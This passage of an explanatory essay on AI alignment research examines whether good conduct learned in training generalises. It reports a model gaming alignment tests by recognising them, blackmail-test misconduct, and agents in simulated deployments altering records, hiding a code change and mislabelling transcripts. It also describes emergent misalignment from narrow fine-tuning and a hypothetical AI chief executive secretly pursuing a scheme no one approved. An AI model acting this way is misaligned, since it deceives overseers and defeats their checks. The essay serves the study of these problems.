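The time experiment matters because developers might hope to keep a model's conduct up to date by regularly training it on recent tasks. Each update would then fix the latest failures but not prevent new ones the following year.

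Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect these artificial examples to resemble natural failures closely. The design also made some results nearly inevitable. All three policies in the time experiment refused questions from 2027, so the model could have answered them only if training had created a new policy.

A real model might also contain a policy of answering everything, but on labels A, D and F that policy would earn the same reward as the one that answers only those three. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two policies tie for the best reward, the one that starts with the larger weight pulls further ahead. Whether the model behaves well elsewhere would then depend on which policy had more weight before reinforcement learning, and these experiments can't show which policy that would be in an ordinary chatbot.

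### Training on the decisions that matter

Because a model's conduct may not carry over to important situations, the researcher who pictured the training data as an island has proposed training on those situations directly. Developers would generate many scenarios in which the model must decide, for example, whether to evade human control or what to do with an opportunity to take power, varying the setting, length and detail. The model would no longer have to work out from small everyday tasks how to behave when the stakes are high.

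Commenters replied that Anthropic seemed to have tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had made the model better at recognising tests. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real. The proposer found this worrying, but suspected that the training scenarios had been too few and too similar.

Kutasov and colleagues' report supports part of the reply. Of its released models, Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on dilemmas resembling its blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no misconduct on that test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. In experiments, training on such dilemmas reduced misconduct on the test but not in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect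 without making it much rarer.

These results would look the same whether the model had learned to recognise tests or only a narrow rule about one type of dilemma. Barzdukas and colleagues cite more direct evidence for the first explanation, including a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt and Alexa Pan, who write in its title that Sonnet 4.5's gaming of alignment tests "seems caused by training on alignment evals".

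The content of the training examples made a large difference. The table gives the average rate of misconduct on three tests, for versions of Claude Sonnet 4:

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also discuss values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
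| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data least resembled the tests, since the model only had to advise somebody else about a decision. Yet it worked as well as a dataset of test-like dilemmas 28 times its size, and the model trained on it also did best overall on an older version of the automated audit. The quality of the responses mattered too, as misconduct was 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each response to fit Anthropic's written principles.

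This is the best evidence for the premise about conduct. Good behaviour carried over from conversations to a quite different task, apparently because the model learned reasons as well as actions from the examples. However, the evidence comes from the developer, and the tests measure only a few kinds of misconduct.

The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. That is encouraging for the models that never trained on similar dilemmas. But a follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog describes new simulated deployments in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Scoring zero on the blackmail test evidently didn't rule out misconduct in other settings.

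Bad conduct can carry over as well. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes studies in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject, such as harmful advice, made it misbehave across many others. It also cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training. A developer who relies on a small set of examples to teach good conduct broadly therefore has to worry about what else the model might pick up from its training data.

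### When people have no settled preference

All these experiments depend on somebody knowing what the model should have done. Stuart's *Beyond the human training distribution* gives an example in which nobody knows this. An AI chief executive, trained to maximise a company's share price, has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, to serve as companions and personal assistants. Shareholders receive the prototypes. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes. The shareholders now own the only such teddies, which bring them status and are excellent at managing their social media accounts. The AI had planned all of this, and none of it was illegal at the time.

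Anyone can understand the situation from this description, so it counts as inside the training distribution under the coverage argument. But Stuart designed it to lie outside what he calls the human training distribution, the real and imagined situations about which people already have at least vague preferences. He says he needs to think more and know more, especially about whether the teddies can suffer.

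People could at least try to estimate whether the teddies in the story are worth more to the shareholders than the shares they lost. It is harder to decide whether making the teddies was right. People would probably compare them to pets, servants or medical uses of human tissue, and Stuart notes that their conclusion might depend on which comparison came to mind first. Developers could pay people to judge the scenario and train a model on their answers, but the model would learn first reactions that those people might later give up.

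A supporter could answer that the model need not know the right answer, because it could learn to stop and ask whenever people have not made up their minds. That rule would have prevented the teddy plan, which depended on nobody objecting until the shareholders had the prototypes. The rule works less well for side effects. Stuart points out that even a harmless company might employ someone who spends their salary on making such teddies, and that a very capable AI could foresee many such consequences. The AI could not ask about all of them, so it would have to decide which ones people would want to hear about.
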